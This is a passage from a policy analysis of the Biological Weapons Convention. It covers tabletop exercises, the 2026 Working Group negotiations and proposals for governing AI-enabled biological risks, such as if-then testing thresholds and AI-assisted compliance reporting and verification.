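NTI's own past exercises allow a rough version of this comparison. In 2019, after a scenario without AI, Cameron and colleagues wrote that the BWC lacked the resources to support an international response to an attack and that its role was unclear if a non-state group claimed responsibility. In the next year's scenario a government was responsible, and participants discussed the distrust that grows when nobody can check what a state's laboratories are doing. Cameron and colleagues described verification as stuck in a political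 stalemate. The complaint that the treaty is badly equipped is therefore older than the worry about AI, and its content depends on the attacker. A terrorist attack draws attention to weak national laws and unclear duties, while a secret state programme draws attention to the lack of inspectors.

Severance and colleagues say that their scenario represents a much broader range of AI-enabled threats, and that its lessons therefore apply to those too. That may be true of the advice on managed access, since checking users could hinder many kinds of attacker. It is much less convincing for the lessons about the treaty. A false accusation against an innocent state, or a government that hides a weapons project inside a vaccine programme, would make Articles V and VI central, and neither appears in the Munich exercise.

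The recommendations do not return to the subject either. The paper finds existing security arrangements inadequate and proposes research, institutes, a forum and better defences, none of which would change the BWC. The participants had little appetite for new treaties and preferred targeted improvements to existing arrangements, but they specified none for the BWC. To do that, they would have needed a different exercise, in which some of them played Ankovia's foreign ministry and had to decide what to ask for, whom to ask and what evidence to send, while others played the governments that could refuse.

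## What have rehearsals of the Biological Weapons Convention's procedures shown?

Nobody in the Munich exercise tried to use the BWC, so it could not show how well the treaty's procedures would work. Other organisers have rehearsed them directly. Scientists have held a mock meeting of an advisory body that does not yet exist, investigators have deployed to an invented outbreak in Berlin, and diplomats have practised asking for help under Article VII. The mock meeting was entirely about AI, but AI seems to have had no part in the Berlin and Article VII scenarios. They are still relevant to AI because a blood sample or a request for help would go through the same steps whether or not the attacker had used an AI tool.

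### A mock advisory body

BWC members have argued for years about a science and technology advisory mechanism, a standing process for giving them scientific advice. In the favoured design, a large body open to experts from every state party would gather information on a topic, and a smaller body would then study it more closely. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, tried out this design with the US National Academies. *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024) is the technical account of the trial.

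An online meeting on 14 November 2023 stood in for the large body and was meant to narrow down the questions for the second meeting. The second meeting, held in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, stood in for the small body. It had 38 participants from 32 countries and all five of the UN's regional groups, and another 20 people were invited to observe online. The people running the sessions included scientists from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Iran and Argentina, and one participant played the body's science adviser. Both meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it.

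The organisers chose AI as the test subject. In Trieste the participants first heard three briefings. Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg spoke about AI and the BWC, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria described South African projects that use AI to track pests and disease, and Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham presented NTI's 2023 report on AI and the life sciences. The participants then split into two groups, and each group answered the same four questions about AI in the context of the BWC:

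1. How could it help biotechnology and international cooperation?
2. How could it harm them?
3. How could it strengthen security?
4. How could it weaken security?

The questions dealt with cooperation as much as security. This matters in Geneva because many governments care more about Article X, which promises shared science, than about weapons they have no wish to build. It also worked against the participants' habit, which they noticed themselves, of drifting towards the dangers when they discussed AI.

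### What the scientists agreed about AI

The participants considered LLMs and biological design tools highly relevant to the treaty. They singled out the use of AI to design and produce proteins as immediately relevant and suggested that a temporary working group of specialists examine it. They also wanted AI's effects on biology reviewed continuously, perhaps as a standing item on the advisory body's agenda, and proposed a primer for diplomats explaining what the tools can do and what it takes to turn a digital design into something physical.

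The participants noted that AI produces digital outputs, so anybody who wants a biological material still needs a laboratory, equipment and trained people. They said nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a weapon with AI. They also said automation reduces the need for some laboratory skills but creates a need for others, such as keeping the robots running. They worried that alarm about AI could draw attention away from older and more likely biological threats.

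They were firmer about disinformation, which they called a tangible challenge. One example was a research paper with false or manipulated data, published to support a story about a biological threat. A fake paper could do more damage in a BWC dispute than a fake video, because delegates who distrust videos may still accept what looks like a scientific article.

Participants' answers to the first two questions conflict on access to technology. In answer to the first, they wrote that AI could narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries by helping them share and analyse information. In answer to the second, they wrote that it could widen the gap, because the tools take money and expertise to use well. The InterAcademy Partnership explains that the first discussion had left out these requirements. A real advisory body would have had to resolve the conflict before it could give governments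 useful advice on AI and Article X.

One of the technical judgements soon became outdated. In February 2024 the Trieste participants said one limit of the design tools was that protein design did not extend to more complex systems such as viruses, though they added that some of the limits might ease with time. In August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the BWC Working Group, opened a session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A government still relying on the Trieste assessment by then would have been out of date, which is a better argument for continuous review than any the participants made at the time.

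### What the trial run left out

The participants accepted the record of their discussion as accurate and informally endorsed the report. By design, they made no recommendations, which probably made agreement much easier. Thirty-eight scientists could accept that AI might both widen and narrow a gap between countries, because the report only had to list both views. If they had been asked whether states should restrict access to a particular tool, some would have had to give way or write a dissent.

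A separate procedural report examined whether the mechanism would work, including how to choose topics, recruit a diverse set of experts and keep the process transparent. The InterAcademy Partnership concluded from the trial that the mechanism is feasible and valuable. The meetings support part of that conclusion, because they show that a two-stage process can bring scientists from 32 countries together on a difficult subject and produce a readable text within four months. However, the organisers were judging their own event, and they credited much of its success to their own networks' role as neutral hosts.

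Those networks also removed the hardest part of the job, because the academies could invite people they thought suitable. In the real mechanism, governments will nominate the experts and may disagree about the choice. The table compares the trial with the text BWC members were considering at the end of August 2026.

| Question | Trial run, 2023–24 | Draft text, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs to the larger body? | Invited experts | Experts from any state party |
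| How big is the smaller body? | 38 participants | Up to 25 members |
| Who picks the members? | The organisers | States nominate; wording on gender and regional balance still open |
| How often does it report? | Once | Every year, with a compilation every five years |
| What happens when experts disagree? | The report listed the different views | Role of consensus still in dispute |

The trial also started with a chair already in place, which bypassed a problem that later arose in the real negotiations. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a plan, popular with delegates in February 2026, for the mechanism's chair to draw up a list of members for a review conference to approve. But only a review conference can create the mechanism, so there would be no chair to draw up the first list. A one-off arrangement could solve this. A simulation that began one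 step earlier, with nominations but no committee members, might have revealed the problem two years sooner.

### An invented outbreak in Berlin

Unlike the Trieste scientists, who only had to talk, a team in 2022 practised a full investigation under the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, the arrangement for looking into alleged attacks. The scenario was a fictitious plague outbreak suspected to be a biological attack, and the exercise tested whether the Mechanism could deploy a team quickly and carry out a complex investigation under pressure. According to a summary in IDSA (2025), the UN's disarmament office coordinated the exercise and an international team evaluated it. The scenario as summarised there does not include AI.

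The Mechanism's best-known missions have all concerned chemicals, so for biology a rehearsal is close to the best evidence available. Like other field exercises, this one is better evidence of how fast the team works than of how much time is lost while governments argue about whether to send it.

Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues published the evaluation as *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (2025). The ten authors work at institutes in Switzerland, Germany, Portugal, Canada, Britain and Sweden. Two of them, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, had also helped write the paper on toxic molecules from drug-discovery software, and Invernizzi was a vice-chair in Trieste. They are well qualified to judge an investigation. But if the Mechanism ever reports against a government outside this group of countries, that government will probably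 point out that the people who declared the investigators ready all worked inside it. Evaluators from a wider range of states would make the next assessment harder to dismiss.

The UN has kept preparing since then. The training listed in UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) included a course on transporting toxic and infectious substances and another on working safely in the field. The transport course matters because laboratories cannot analyse samples that a team cannot legally fly to them. None of this training prepares investigators for the polluted information that the Sussex researchers worry about. An organiser could cheaply add such information to an exercise, for instance by mixing forged hospital records with genuine ones and timing how long the team takes to find the forgeries.

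### Practising a request for help

Article VII is a single sentence committing states to help any state endangered by a violation of the convention. It gives no guidance on how to submit a request, what evidence to attach or how other states should respond, and no state has ever used it, according to UNODA's *Operationalising Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention*.

Researchers have therefore been rehearsing Article VII for a decade. The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a French research institute, ran the first tabletop exercise in Geneva in November 2016 with UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. *Emergency assistance* (Nexon, Trapp and Zanders, 2016) is the provisional report. Two more exercises followed in 2019, in Lomé, Togo, and in Geneva, both with the treaty's support unit. According to *Triggering BTWC Article VII* (Zanders, 2019), all three concentrated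 on the decision to trigger the article, meaning the period between the discovery of an outbreak and the Security Council's decision. They did not look at how to organise the assistance.

It is sensible for exercises to concentrate on Article VII, because its wording puts the requesting state in a difficult position. The state must persuade the Security Council that it is in danger and that a violation of the treaty caused the danger. Doctors can show the danger within days, but proof of a violation may take months, if it comes at all, and the patients need medicine in the meantime. The state could ask for ordinary humanitarian help without mentioning weapons, but it would then not be using Article VII.

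For the third exercise, the organisers replaced the usual human pandemic with a fictional series of anthrax outbreaks that mostly affected herd animals but also led to human casualties, as The Trench's *Third tabletop exercise on emergency assistance in case of biological weapon use* reports. The treaty also covers weapons against animals and plants. The change is useful because it brings in different people. A vet or an agriculture ministry may notice the outbreak first, and may never have heard of the BWC.

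The United States funded the next round, a workshop on 18 and 19 May 2026 and a tabletop exercise on 21 and 22 July, both held by the BWC's support unit and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a training institute. UNODA's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) presents the key findings of both, along with the article's history and the recent negotiations over it. Neither the Geneva centre's description of the publication nor the UN's outline of the project mentions AI.

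According to UNODA (2026), one aim of the American funding was to broaden support among BWC members for making Article VII usable. The organisers were therefore partly trying to persuade participants, whose enthusiasm is weak evidence that the procedure would work. There is stronger evidence that it would not, since diplomats were still working out how a state would ask for help ten years after the first exercise. This problem would arise even without AI, which would mainly add to the arguments over evidence.

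### Short exercises for the negotiators

The Working Group's own leaders, its chair and the "friends of the chair" (diplomats who each lead the talks on one subject), also had a tabletop exercise. United Nations' *BWC WG Chair and Friends of the Chair* (2026), a timetable, lists it for 11:00 to 13:00 on 29 June at the Palais des Nations in Geneva. The UN does not appear to have published the scenario or the results, so it is not known whether the exercise involved AI. Two hours is enough for a scenario prompt and a discussion, and it would be unwise to infer much more about the event.

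AI was central to another exercise that summer. On the first day of the August session, UNODA and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit organisation, ran "Outbreak Unknown", a simulation in which teams of delegates dealt with a fast-moving health emergency and then discussed how to govern AI in biology. It took place during a 90-minute lunch break and required no technical background. It was more a lesson than a test, so there is no reason to expect findings from it.

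On the last day, RAND, an American research organisation, presented a tabletop exercise that was closer to a test. It looked at how BWC members might respond to an ambiguous biological event when new technology makes it harder to tell what happened and who did it. This was the part of the problem left out of NTI's scenario. UNODA describes the exercise as a contribution to the debates on scientific advice and on Article VII.

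VERTIC, a British organisation that studies verification, and King's College London ran a different kind of test. Using a method from nuclear inspections, they mapped the steps of hypothetical weapons programmes and listed what an outsider might be able to observe at each step. They then checked which of these signs the treaty's yearly forms would pick up. UNIDIR (2026) reports that this revealed key practical gaps. The method doesn't require diplomats to play roles, so it is easy to repeat with a hypothetical programme that uses AI.

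UNIDIR also briefs delegates directly. In February 2026 it held an online session on advanced AI, with speakers from the European Union's AI Office, two non-profits (the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI) and the University of Cambridge. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a format that paired concrete problems for the treaty with possible responses. At the August session, UNIDIR and the support unit brought in people who had worked with other scientific advisory bodies, including the OPCW's. One lesson was that scientific advice has little effect until someone translates it for diplomats. Another was that openly recording dissent in a report can be more useful than forcing a consensus.

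Briefings like these have to be repeated because diplomats change posts every few years. Before the 2022 review conference, several organisations put a lot of effort into teaching delegates how scientific advice works. By February 2026, Richard Guthrie of CBW Events thought that perhaps only a handful of the current delegates had received this training, and he noticed the difference in what some of them said. The same must be true of exercises, since the delegates who learned something in Lomé in 2019 have mostly moved on.

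### What the Working Group agreed in 2026

The Working Group has to adopt its final report by consensus and send it to the review conference in 2027. The text covers seven subjects, including verification and Article VII, and would set up two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation under Article X.

Delegates have worked through the draft paragraph by paragraph. The secretariat marks a paragraph green once the full meeting has agreed to it and yellow if only an informal meeting has. Green text is agreed *ad referendum*, which here means delegates accept each part assuming they will later accept the whole. CBW Events explains that if the whole report fails, no state is bound by its earlier agreement to the parts.

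The proportion of agreed text has risen quickly:

| End of session | Agreed text |
|---|---|
| Seventh, December 2025 | About half, all green |
| Eighth, February 2026 | About 75 per cent, green and yellow |
| Ninth, August 2026 | 93.5 per cent, green and yellow |

These figures count words and don't measure difficulty. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Meyer compared the work to climbing in the Himalayas, where the trouble comes in the last steps. At the start of the August session he had set aside the hardest subjects so that the rest could progress, and those subjects make up much of what remains.

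In February, delegates adopted four linked paragraphs as a package, again *ad referendum*. An early version would have put the existing database of offers and requests under Article X and a planned one for Article VII in a single online portal. Russia has long wanted to keep the two articles separate, while most other members think that help with a laboratory or a disease surveillance system serves both. The Pakistani diplomat who brokered the text said everyone could be "equally unhappy" with it. UNODA also records the *ad referendum* adoption of the Article VII part of the report, which contains draft recommendations on assistance, response and preparedness. A state in trouble could then look up offers of help, though it would still need the Security Council's agreement.

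Delegates agree that a further working group should take up verification after 2027. By the end of August they had settled nearly all of the list of topics it may discuss. They have disagreed throughout about whether any measures would have to be legally binding.

### The advisory mechanism on paper

The advisory mechanism has developed considerably since Trieste. It would have a Review Group, open to experts from all members, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25. Its experts would serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The members' regular dues would pay for the committee, so it would not depend on donors. It could also set up temporary working groups at 60 days' notice, or less if the groups' members agree. The Trieste participants had asked for such groups on AI.

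How quickly such a group can start depends heavily on who may set it up. In February some states wanted only the review conferences, which meet about every five years, to have this power, while others wanted the annual meeting of members to have it too. If a worrying AI tool appeared in early 2028, a few months after the next review conference, experts might have to wait until 2032 under the first rule for permission to study it. A third, much faster option was a silence procedure, in which the chair proposes a group and it goes ahead unless at least one state objects. In August delegates agreed on a paragraph that allows groups "for a specific time", though the annual meeting's role was still among the subjects Meyer had set aside.

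The other big dispute is whether the experts' reports should require consensus. Some delegations want this, though many of them would accept a text that sets out the different views, as the Trieste report did. Requiring strict consensus would be a mistake, because an expert whose government disliked a finding could remove it by refusing to agree, and readers would never know it had been there. The OPCW's AI group worked by consensus and produced a useful report, but its members were not assessing whether anyone had broken a treaty.

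The last meeting in August is a good example of such disputes. A small group on scientific advice, led by Pakistan's delegation, had drafted four paragraphs. The meeting accepted two of them, without the words "by consensus". Russia wanted brackets, which mark disagreement, around all of another paragraph because of its link to the consensus principle, and the text went back to an older version. The last paragraph stalled over gender balance and regional representation. Uganda's delegate said that his country has a great many outbreaks and that he would be shocked if people met to discuss them without anyone from the places affected. Earlier in the week, the United States had been the only delegation not to join a compromise on this wording.

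Russia and Iran had raised the main objections in earlier sessions, but they were not solely responsible for the delay. In August the United States also held up wording on who could give money to a cooperation fund, and India, Cuba, Germany and others wanted their own changes. Several delegates said they were seeing a text for the first time because they could not be in every small group at once. Some countries have only one person available for most of a session. Most exercises give each country a full team, which makes consensus look easier than it is.

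The August session ended with a short procedural report and no decision on substance. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

### The December session

The Working Group's tenth session, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, takes up the last five days of its mandate. The session opened with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who warned that AI was making the means to develop biological weapons easier to get. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he said the treaty still lacks a permanent body to assess science and technology, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation, and any way to verify compliance. The advisory mechanism was therefore still only a draft when the session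 began.

If delegates adopt the report, the review conference in 2027 can set up the mechanism. Meyer wants parts of the package to take effect immediately at that conference, since a slower process might not produce anything until the next one, in 2032. If delegates don't adopt the report, the green paragraphs bind nobody. Guthrie reports that a few delegates are already wondering whether to take the work elsewhere, and he suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as the obvious place. It bans the use of biological weapons, so investigations and the scientific advice to support them would fit under it. It also has no equivalent of Article X, so governments would not have to bargain over two mechanisms at once. But the governments that care most about access to technology would have less reason to take part.

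## Which governance responses have been proposed, and do they need new treaty rules?

Governments can act to reduce the danger from AI without waiting for the BWC Working Group. Some proposed responses need only a company's decision, and others need a national law or a deal among a few countries. The rest need the agreement of all 189 BWC members, so a single delegation can block them.

Amending either treaty is difficult. An amendment to the BWC takes effect once a majority of members, which currently means 95 states, have accepted it. But it binds only those that accept, so a government with a secret weapons programme could decline. An amendment to the CWC fails if any member votes against it, although technical changes, such as additions to the schedules, follow an easier procedure. BWC members have never amended their treaty and instead use review conferences to agree by consensus on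 what its existing words mean.

The proposals take four broad approaches. Governments could make better use of existing rules, build safeguards outside the treaties, use AI to help carry out the treaties, or widen what the BWC covers.

### Making the existing rules work

One argument for leaving the treaties unchanged is that both already ban weapons made with AI's help. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on this use of AI as "disconnected from reality". The BWC's history supports that view, since its members have failed for 25 years to agree on how to check laboratories. AI systems would be harder to define and check because, unlike laboratories at fixed sites, they change every few months.

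Many governments also make little use of existing measures. The BWC's yearly forms are voluntary, but they are the main way members show one another what they are doing. Smith and colleagues report that 136 of the 189 members have submitted at least one form since 2020, but only 60 have submitted one every year. By mid-2025, 35 members had never submitted one, although the forms began in 1987. Staff shortages and turnover seem to be the main causes, more than political resistance. If so, training and a little money would help more than a new rule.

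The biggest weakness of the existing ban is that intent is hard to prove. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, proposes keeping the BWC's definition but making it easier to apply. Auditors would score a laboratory or factory from 1 (good) to 4 (bad) on the riskiness of its work, the quality of its management, its carelessness about safety and its openness. The average score would place the facility in one of four tiers. A Tier 4 rating could lead to an international investigation without anyone first having to prove what the owners intended.

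Averaging the scores is a mistake, though. Suppose a state hides a weapons project in a well-run laboratory. The project scores 1 for its close supervision and 1 for its flawless safety plans. It scores 4 for openness because it refuses all visitors, and 2 for technical risk because it has good containment and a plausible cover story. The average is 2, and Bijl and colleagues describe Tier 2 research as probably peaceful. A careless university laboratory could easily score worse. A rule that any single 4 leads to further questions would fix this problem.

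A government could use the scheme at home without other countries' agreement, but international visits would require it. Bijl and colleagues expect arguments about sovereignty, trade secrets and what counts as negligence. The BWC also has no trained auditors to carry out the visits.

### Safeguards outside the treaties

Companies and national agencies can act much faster than 189 governments. They also control things that the treaties reach only indirectly, such as who may use a design tool or order DNA. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on American policy (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), examines ways to prevent an attack in four areas: general AI models, biological data, biological AI tools, and DNA orders and laboratories. Other chapters cover detecting, tracing and recovering from an attack.

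An expert workshop in Paris, which was not a scenario exercise, produced a broader list. RAND's European arm and NTI brought together about 25 experts from governments, industry and research institutions alongside the AI Action Summit in February 2025, within days of NTI's Munich exercise. The participants filled in questionnaires beforehand and then held three sessions. These covered risk thresholds and ways to reduce risk, what researchers should study, and how organisations could share resources and good practice.

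The participants wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. This is a fair criticism of exercises like the one in Munich. A story about an engineered pandemic may persuade a minister that AI matters, but a regulator can't tell from it which tool to restrict or when. The participants strongly supported "if-then" thresholds, in which a defined trigger leads to a response chosen in advance. They also wanted institutions to measure AI's effects together, share information without exposing private data, and use access controls and audits.

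They proposed eight actions:

1. Form flexible "coalitions of the willing" to develop solutions that can change as the technology does.
2. Choose focal points for cooperation, through bodies such as the World Health Organization and UN institutes.
3. Improve coordination among government agencies and regulators.
4. Develop international standards, including shared safety frameworks.
5. Use scenario planning to prepare.
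6. Explain the risks clearly to different audiences.
7. Invest in measuring risk, in assessment tools and in safe places to test AI.
8. Innovate responsibly, balancing progress against risk.

None of these actions requires a change to the BWC or even a decision by its members. The call for scenario planning is in slight tension with the complaint about hypothetical scenarios, but the two are compatible if planners use scenarios to rehearse a response and measurements to decide when to start it. Several of the actions, such as coordinating well and innovating responsibly, are so vague that any government can claim to be doing them. The call for measurement is the most useful, because RAND reports that scientists and officials still don't fully understand what the most advanced models can do in biology or how much harm they could enable.

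A coalition of the willing would leave out AI developers in unwilling countries, and those countries may also resent its rules. According to NTI, delegates at the August 2026 BWC session were still divided over transfer controls. Managed access, the option that did best in Munich, would give them another issue to dispute. BWC members could not veto a company's rules for its own customers, but an aggrieved government could hold up other business in Geneva.

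### An if-then rule from trigger to response

Suppose a national AI institute and a developer agree on a rule for a chatbot. The indicator is how much the chatbot helps beginners with a harmless laboratory task that calls for general skills. Thirty volunteers try the task with the chatbot, and thirty others try it with only a search engine. The trigger is a success rate at least 20 percentage points higher in the chatbot group.

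If a test result reaches the trigger, the developer must tell the institute within a day and limit the relevant features to users who pass a check. The institute then repeats the test with new volunteers. The limits end if the second result falls clearly below the trigger, or if the developer adds a safeguard that proves effective in testing. A developer that thinks the test was unfair can appeal to an independent panel.

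The rule can be no more reliable than the measurement it depends on. In this invented case, 20 per cent of beginners succeed without the chatbot. The table compares a worrying chatbot, which raises the success rate to 50 per cent, with one that makes no difference. The table's approximate percentages show how often chance alone would give the wrong answer.

| Volunteers per group | Trigger | Worrying chatbot missed | Useless chatbot flagged |
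|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 points | 16% | 4% |
| 30 | 10 points | 3% | 21% |
| 120 | 20 points | 4% | Almost never |

Lowering the threshold catches more of the worrying chatbots but produces many more false alarms. Recruiting four times as many volunteers catches more of them with fewer false alarms, but takes four times the effort. Debates about where to set the threshold should therefore also cover the size of the test.

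Such a rule lets everyone agree on the response before they know whose product is at fault. However, the harmless task may be a poor guide to dangerous work, and the rule does not bind developers who never agreed to it. A national law could bind them within one country. Article IV of the BWC already requires members to enforce the ban at home, so a government could pass such a law without consulting the other members.

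Similar rules could apply to the behaviour of states. *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, proposes a list of warning signs and a set of scenarios that would trigger an investigation. A designated BWC body would collect the data and place each state on a scale that separates states that lack the capacity to comply from those that break the rules on purpose, and states could appeal.

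The distinction is sensible, because a poor country with weak laboratory rules needs help, not an accusation. But Zakaria and Naik's warning signs include unusual outbreaks, a sudden burden on hospitals, new export controls and drastic legislation, and nearly every country would have shown several of these in 2020. The scale may be gradual, but one of its labels, "purposeful non-compliance", is still an accusation. BWC members would have to agree by consensus to create a body that could make that accusation.

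### Using AI to carry out the BWC

Smith and colleagues, who work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), look for uses of AI that create no new obligations. Their proposal for the yearly forms is the easiest to follow in detail. The official who sends in a country's report depends on several ministries for the contents. One may know about disease outbreaks, another about defence research and another about new laws. The official would use an LLM on a secure government system, connected to these documents and to earlier reports. In an invented country, the work might go like this:

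1. The ministries send their documents, some of them scans or free text.
2. The model extracts the facts that the forms ask for, such as each laboratory's type and the laws that apply to it, and puts them into a common format.
3. It compares the new facts with last year's report. Last year the country listed three high-containment laboratories, and now it lists two. The draft also cites a regulation that parliament has replaced.
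4. The model flags both points without deciding what they mean.
5. The official calls the health ministry and learns that one laboratory closed in March. The official explains this in the report and corrects the citation.
6. The model drafts the text. The official checks it against the documents, records how the model contributed, and sends the report to Geneva.

Officials have to check the draft against the source documents. An official who approves a fluent draft without opening them may know less about the report than one who typed it by hand, and Smith and colleagues warn about this growing distance from the data. The software would do little about lying, because a dishonest government controls both the documents and the model. Honest governments, however, would probably report more often and make fewer mistakes. This would be a real improvement, since 35 members had never reported, and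 no member could veto it.

Smith and colleagues also suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each report, with the time, on a shared ledger. Anyone with access could then check whether the report had been altered since, but not whether it was true.

The same kind of software could monitor laboratories and production processes, as it already does in drug factories, and alert staff when readings drift out of their normal range. Many laboratories now keep digital records of their stocks, equipment and who entered which room. A model could learn a facility's usual pattern from these records and flag departures for a person to examine. A regulator could use these flags to decide where to inspect next. This would help most when inspectors can't travel, as happened during the COVID-19 pandemic.

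A flagged record might indicate a theft, but it might also result from a faulty freezer or a new research grant, which are far more common. The method suits a regulator worried about a dishonest employee, but it is much less effective against a dishonest government, which can leave its own secret laboratory out of the system.

Export licensing is further along in using AI, and the results are a reason to keep people in charge. Smith and colleagues reported in March 2026 that general-purpose chatbots were often wrong when users gave them a country's control lists and asked them to classify a product. The models mishandled the lists' layers of conditions and exceptions. Some companies and institutes have therefore built tools that take a researcher through a series of questions and pass doubtful cases to a specialist. A South Korean agency uses AI for the first sorting of large batches of nuclear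 items. Australia's defence department offers the public an assistant that answers questions about its export rules, with a warning that the answers may be wrong.

### The American verification proposal

The United States has proposed something much more ambitious. On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly an American-led effort to enforce the BWC, built around "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised people who follow the treaty, because the United States had rejected the draft protocol in 2001 and had shown little enthusiasm for verification since. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

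The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the government published no plan to go with it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by a veteran observer of BWC meetings, describes what followed. The United States sent no working paper to the Working Group's session in December 2025. On 15 December it held a lunchtime event where Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, listed possible uses of AI. These included helping states with their yearly forms, flagging worrying research, detecting and tracing attacks, and screening DNA orders. DiNanno said AI might eventually support verification but did not explain how.

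UNODA's flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three discussion questions, starting with "What exactly is AI?" Officials from three other departments spoke mostly about AI in general. They sidestepped an NGO representative's questions about how to ensure that such a system worked and kept people's confidence. In March 2026, Smith and colleagues wrote that BWC members had not taken AI-enabled verification beyond exploratory discussion.

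Fluegel thinks the critics have focused too much on technical details. In Fluegel's view, the speech matters because a reluctant government showed interest, and diplomats should steer that interest towards things AI can already do. For example, the United States could supply poorer members with American AI tools for medical research and for their BWC reports. This would meet its duty to cooperate under Article X and promote its own industry. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, suggests testing whether China would join in, since China may be more flexible about biological weapons than about nuclear ones.

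Fluegel's plan might well appeal to Washington, but it would make other countries depend on American software to show that they obey a treaty. Technology was not the only obstacle to verification even before the speech. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) had already described a gap between what is technically possible in verification and how BWC members see it, and better software does not change how they see it.

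Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes such a system more concretely than the US government has. The system would gather the yearly forms and public information such as laws, budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. It would flag unusual changes for a human analyst to review, and a state that was still concerned could ask questions under Article V. Even this modest version faces serious objections.

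False alarms would be common. The system might flag a laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing because of a retirement or a lost grant. Open countries would also attract more suspicion than closed ones. If the system wrongly flags one document in a thousand, a country with 200,000 relevant documents online gets 200 false flags, and a country with 2,000 gets two, even if both obey the treaty.

Much of the best information is confidential. According to the BWC support unit's 2025 annual report, 113 members submitted their forms and 74 of them restricted access, leaving 39 public reports, from about a fifth of the membership. Members could let an official system read the restricted reports, but it would then hold sensitive details about laboratories around the world, which would make it a target for spies.

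A hostile government could also plant false documents for the system to find. Smith and colleagues discuss a related danger for export licensing, where outsiders might feed a model misleading data, and one remedy is to keep the tool closed to the public. Secrecy would help protect this system from tampering too, but it would make the findings harder to accept, because an accused state would want to see how the system had reached them. As a compromise, experts from several regions could perhaps inspect the system under confidentiality rules.

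Access would also be unequal. A rich country could run its own analysis and contest a flag, while a country with one overworked official could not. Help under Article X could narrow the gap, but it would need funding.

The hardest dispute would be over who runs the system. Many governments would refuse to let the United States or a single company do it. The BWC's support unit is neutral but has only a handful of staff. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, argue that legitimacy depends on multilateral cooperation and that AI cannot replace human judgement about whether a state has complied. BWC members would therefore have to negotiate who operates the system, what data it uses and how a state can respond to its findings, which are much the same questions that have divided them since 2001.

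Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes starting with a one-year voluntary pilot that uses only existing reports and public data. A flagged state would receive the reasons and could reply in writing before anyone invoked Article V. The organisers would judge the pilot by how many states took part, how many questions they resolved, whether they found it fair and whether reports became more complete.

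Those measures would only show whether states liked the system. To test whether it could recognise a weapons programme, the organisers could add a blind test with invented files, some describing innocent countries and others hypothetical programmes like the ones VERTIC and King's College London mapped, and count how many the system got right. A few willing states could do this without consensus, but new reporting forms or extra duties for the support unit would need the members' agreement.

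### Widening what counts as a biological weapon

The remaining approach would change what the BWC covers. A 2025 competition paper on redefining biological weapons, published by NTI, identifies two gaps: microbes that damage materials such as steel or concrete without making anybody ill, and cyberattacks that could make a laboratory's machines produce something harmful or stop a factory from making vaccines. In 2017 a cyberattack halted some vaccine production at the drug company Merck.

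The paper proposes that members agree that a biological agent includes one that harms "inanimate entities", and that a biological weapon can include computer code. Members would agree to this at a review conference or a special meeting, so the proposal requires a new shared understanding but not necessarily an amendment.

The case for new treaty rules is stronger for materials than for code. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans agents that have no peaceful justification and does not mention targets, so it arguably covers a microbe meant to ruin a bridge. But a review conference in 2006 described the ban as applying to agents whether they affect humans, animals or plants, and a lawyer could argue that this leaves out bridges. Members have disagreed about the treaty's coverage before. After Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft in 1996,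 Denmark and the Netherlands said the BWC did not cover insects, according to Bijl and colleagues.

Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, also calls for measures under the treaty to cover AI-enabled risks, agriculture and materiel. States could widen the measures in this way without changing any definitions.

The proposed wording on code goes too far. Its definition of a biological weapon would include any weapon or computer program designed to disrupt the production of a critical biological commodity for hostile purposes. That would cover a ransomware attack on a vaccine factory and, read literally, a missile aimed at one. Both are already serious wrongs under other laws. Calling them biological weapons would extend the treaty to many ordinary acts of war and crime, although it has no inspectors for the weapons it covers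 now.

A short statement that Article I applies whatever an agent is meant to damage would provide most of the available benefit. It would still need consensus, and any delegation could ask for something in return for agreeing. The paper's other suggestions, such as having suppliers of risky microbes check their customers, could go ahead without such a statement.

### The proposals compared

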